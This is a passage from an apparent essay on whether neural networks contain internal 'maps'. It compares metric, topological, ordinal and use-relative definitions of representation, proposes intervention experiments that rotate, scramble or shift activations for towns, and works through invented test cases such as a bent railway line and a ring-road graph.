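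Stricter definitions add conditions. The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes that some part of the system must respond to the relation itself. Stricter definitions may also require the system to perform several kinds of operation on its internal states, or to use those states when the things they represent are absent. Artiga discusses evidence that rats can use such states in this absence. Before a rat runs along a path, the cells that represent places on it sometimes fire in the order in which the rat will pass those places, which suggests that the rat is planning its route. The relation between the cells that matches distance is their tendency to activate one another, not their physical layout in the brain.

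Artiga doubts that using a structural correspondence is what makes something a clear case of representation. Under loose definitions, simple detectors qualify, and under strict ones, features such as planning may mostly explain why something clearly counts as a representation. This is a serious problem for a general theory of representation, but it matters less here because we can ask which relations a network uses without deciding what all representations have in common.

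Printed maps are a harder case for the position, because a map left in a drawer for a century is still a map even though nobody is using it. *Using and understanding maps* argues more generally that no single notion of representation fits every map, which counts against attempts to explain them all through use. A defender can answer that a printed map has conventions, such as a scale and a key, that its makers chose and its readers can learn. Nobody chose such conventions for a network's activations, so how later layers use the activations is the best available reason to treat one relation rather than another as part of a map.

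For neural networks, this makes the use-relative position the most defensible of the four. Under that position, the word "map" is less informative on its own, because it could refer to a structure used for distances or one used only for connections. A researcher who says a network has a map should therefore also say which relations it preserves, over what range, and whether the network uses them. A match that nobody has tested for use is better described as a map-like arrangement.

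### What an intervention would have to show

Artiga describes a test, which Shea and others have suggested, for whether a system uses the match between its internal relations and external ones. If strengthening the match makes the system more successful and weakening it makes the system less successful, that is evidence of use. Some philosophers have argued that neural networks are useful because their structure matches the world. Artiga replies that these philosophers still have to show that a network does worse when the relations no longer match but everything else stays the same.

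Keeping everything else the same is difficult. Suppose a network answers questions about which of two towns is nearer to a third. If a researcher scrambles the activations for the towns, the answers will probably get worse, but this would happen even if the network used a memorised list, because the later layers were trained on the old activations. Rotating all the activations would preserve every distance between them and could harm the answers just as much.

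A fairer experiment would be to rotate the activations in one copy of the network and scramble them in another, retrain the later layers of both on some pairs of towns, and test them on other pairs. If both copies recovered equally well, the original distances would seem unimportant. If only the rotated copy did well on new pairs, the later layers must be able to use the distances. This would not quite prove that the original network used them, because the later layers would have been retrained.

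A more direct test would shift the activation for a single town. If the network uses a metric map, shifting Lyon's activation by the equivalent of 100 kilometres north should change the distances the network gives from Lyon to every other town, each by the amount geometry predicts. If it uses only a ranking, an answer should change only when the shift makes a different town the nearer one. If it uses only connections, small shifts should make no difference. The researcher should also move a misplaced town's activation to its proper position and check whether the network's mistakes about that town disappear.

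As a control, a researcher must also shift activations by the same amount in directions unrelated to location. If these shifts leave the answers unchanged, the network relies on distance within some smaller set of directions rather than on straight-line distance between whole activations, and the researcher should test metric or ordinal preservation within that set. This would be the right test for the invented network in which a third number separates ports from inland towns.

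Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test. They moved an activation around the circle of weekdays and found that the model made little use of the positions between days.

### Three difficult cases

Three invented examples distinguish the four positions: layout C, where the railway line bends most of the way round a circle; the 100 countries whose clusters are placed at random; and the graph of the ring road, with turns of 9.5 degrees.

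| Position | Layout C | Countries in random positions | Graph of the ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Map by path length, not by straight-line distance | 100 separate maps | Not a map, though its distances are within 5% |
| Topological | Map by continuous shape, but the end stations have false neighbours | Nearly a map by neighbour lists, not by continuous shape | Map |
| Ordinal | Map by path length, not by straight-line distance | 100 separate maps | Map, if distances follow the shorter way round |
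| Use-relative | Depends on how the network compares stations | Map for questions within a country | Map for journeys and approximate shortcuts |

Under the metric and ordinal positions, we can't judge layout C until we choose a distance. Under the use-relative position, the right distance is the one the network uses. If later layers compare stations by straight-line distance, the network will wrongly answer that station 8 is closer to station 1 than station 3 is. If they compute how far along the curve each station lies, they will get every distance right. Two networks could therefore have identical activations for the stations even though only one has an accurate map of the line.

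The layout with randomly placed countries is like an atlas with a correct page for each country but no page showing how they fit together. Calling it a map of the world would be misleading under any of the four positions except a topological one that relies on short neighbour lists, which is a good reason to reject neighbour lists as a sufficient standard for a world map. A network with this layout could still answer which of two French towns is nearer to Paris, and for that purpose it would have an adequate map of France.

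The graph of the ring road fails the metric standard because no single flat layout fits all its labels, but its errors are smaller than the distortions on many printed maps and matter little for most journeys. The wormhole maze is a more extreme case, where the inconsistency sent people in clearly wrong directions.

A researcher could easily miss such an inconsistency in a neural network. Activations are points in a single space, so the distances between them are always consistent, even if the network's knowledge of the places is not. The contradictory information might appear only when the network processes two places at once. The model that Xia and colleagues trained only on answers suggests this is possible, because it stated distances accurately despite its poor probe scores. A researcher could look for contradictions with the two-way comparison from the wormhole maze, by asking a network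 for the direction from one town to another and then for the direction back, and checking whether the answers are opposite.
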